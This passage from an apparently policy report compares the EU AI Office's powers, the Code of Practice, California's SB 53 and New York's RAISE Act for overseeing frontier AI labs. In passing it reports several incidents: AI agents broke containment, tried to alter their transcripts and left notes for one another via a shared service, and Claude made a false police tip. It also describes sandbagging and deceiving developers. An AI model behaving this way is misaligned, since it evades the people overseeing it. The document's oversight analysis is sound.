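| Request information (Article 91) | A written request; the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" beforehand | Supply the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to judge compliance |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The AI Office consults a board of member states' representatives; either the information was insufficient or the office is investigating a systemic risk | Give access through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
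| Order changes (Article 93) | Before ordering a company to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised serious concern | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer them | Pay up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that sends incomplete or misleading information also risks a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

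McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations. The articles on general-purpose models do not mention interviews or visits. However, the 2024 text gave the AI Office wider powers over a finished product that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. These powers, borrowed from product-safety law, include entering business premises without notice. They would probably not apply to a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

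The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, has the most detailed rules on access. The Commission can ask for weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. It can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees", which is close to what Amodei promised outside evaluators at Anthropic. But the Commission decides what an evaluation needs and can fine a company that refuses. It can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the Commission's testers did, so the lab would not learn which questions to prepare for next time.

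Commenting on an earlier draft of these rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that testers who can only send a model questions may miss one that is underperforming on purpose. It cited METR's test of OpenAI's o3, in which METR had little of the information it needed to interpret the results. The final rules allow much deeper access, but the AI Office will need people who can use it.

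The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The company can file objections but has no other say in the choice, whereas a lab chooses its own verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both had agreements with OpenAI in 2026, so the Commission would have to weigh those, though they would not automatically exclude either organization.

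A full case would be slow, but the Commission can act faster in an emergency. If it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the EU market.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties are broad. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns them into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the law. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission, but Meta refused.

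Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before its release, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe in the relevant respect, or if they looked early and found nobody qualified. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could matter a lot. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

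The Code requires less on internal use. A company must send the AI Office a report on each new model, describing how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An official could therefore learn that a lab is using a model to build its successor, but often only after months of internal use, because the report normally arrives around the time of release. The company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

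The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights.

### Enforcement since August

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how labs prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company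 that does not answer gets another request and then risks a fine.

The Commission also looked into the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On October 9, about 11 weeks after OpenAI announced its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had formally demanded information from both companies.

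The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, describes the questions, some of which came from an advisory panel of outside experts, mostly academics. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. Greg Casar had asked Anthropic for much the same list, but unlike him, the Commission can fine a company for withholding information. The Commission's account mentions no model evaluations or fines.

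The companies may also be able to argue that the Act does not cover what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the labs' testing. The exemption would be strongest for the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had not yet released. It looks weaker for the Hugging Face case, because one of the models involved, OpenAI's flagship Sol, had gone on general sale days earlier. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks that stem from their development, and the Commission could argue that this duty covers a lab's testing practices once it has such a model on the market. If the exemption does cover internal testing, the AI Office will have strong powers over released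 models but much weaker ones over internal testing, where several of the year's worst incidents began.

Reports of the AI Office's staffing vary. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before August, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers, and McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people. They were probably counting different groups. Forty specialists divided among ten developers would be four per company, a third of the average team at a large New York bank in 2014. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission faced criticism at home over the speed and resources of its enforcement.

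### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write and publish their own safety frameworks, review them at least once a year and comply with them. Each framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act.

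Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. No other American law in force gives a government regular information about models that only a lab's staff can use. But the company does the assessment, writes the summary and largely decides what goes into it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

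Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers injuries or deaths after someone tampers with or steals model weights, or after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but some agents tried to alter their transcripts, so OpenAI could have argued either way about whether it had to report. Claude's false police tip would almost certainly not have counted.

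California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The Commission has its own confidential reporting tool, but SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign regulators, so an employee in California who used the tool would have to rely on other protections.

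New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike in California, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to examining companies, but few of its examiners are likely to know how to assess a training run.

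### Asking the right question

The objections about physical evidence and scattered sites hardly apply to these laws, which require records wherever they are kept. A lab cannot avoid SB 53 by moving a training run to another state.

The shortage of expertise still matters, because officials get answers only to the questions they think of. If an official had asked OpenAI in early June 2026 for a list of recent security incidents, the list might well have left out the agents' notes to one another, which staff had not treated as important. The official would have needed to ask something like whether agents had used any shared service to communicate. Members of the EU's scientific panel can help by suggesting questions that a small office might miss. California chose an agency best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes to receive reports, and that agency may need to borrow experts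 even to recognize a worrying summary.

The formal procedures are slow compared with the pace of model releases. A company gets 21 days to answer the Commission's findings, about half the gap between Anthropic's major releases last summer, and the investigation would come before that. The EU regulation provides for companies to share information in "real or near real-time", with the Commission choosing the method and duration. This could support something like the remote feed in the training-run example. But the clause only covers how companies send information, so a company might challenge a demand for a permanent feed not tied to a particular investigation.

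The companies also write most of the record. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably include a report that missed incidents the lab had not noticed. Under this kind of law, a company is also harder to catch breaking its own rules if they are vague. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

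### What a resident would add

A whistleblower law helps when an employee is alarmed, so it probably would not have brought the agents' notes at OpenAI to regulators' attention. A resident who heard about the notes in conversation could have told colleagues in Brussels or Sacramento which records to request. In California, someone who knew the lab could also compare the quarterly summary with what its staff were doing with their models.

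The Commission could create something close to a temporary resident regulator under its present powers. It could appoint an outside expert for an evaluation, demand employee-level access and set a period of several months. This would resemble METR's position at Anthropic, except that the company could not end it. But an evaluation needs a legal ground and a time limit, and the rules give testers access to a model but no right to work in the company's offices or talk to its staff. A permanent resident would probably require amending the Act.

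A lab could also offer to host an overseer to avoid a recall, much as foreign investors accept monitors to get a deal past CFIUS. If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks about that risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make them legally binding. American labs might accept a resident overseer more readily than the US government would. President Trump was already irritated by the EU's large fines on American technology companies, and a European official based in San Francisco could become a diplomatic problem.

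SB 53 gives California no right to inspect a lab, so only the legislature could authorize resident state inspectors. In the meantime, a lab could promise its evaluators access in its published framework, and it would then break state law if it shut them out while the promise was in force. This protection would be limited, because a lab can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it would have to withdraw the promise publicly. New York could set up a resident program more easily because it has experienced bank examiners, but most of the labs have their headquarters in California.
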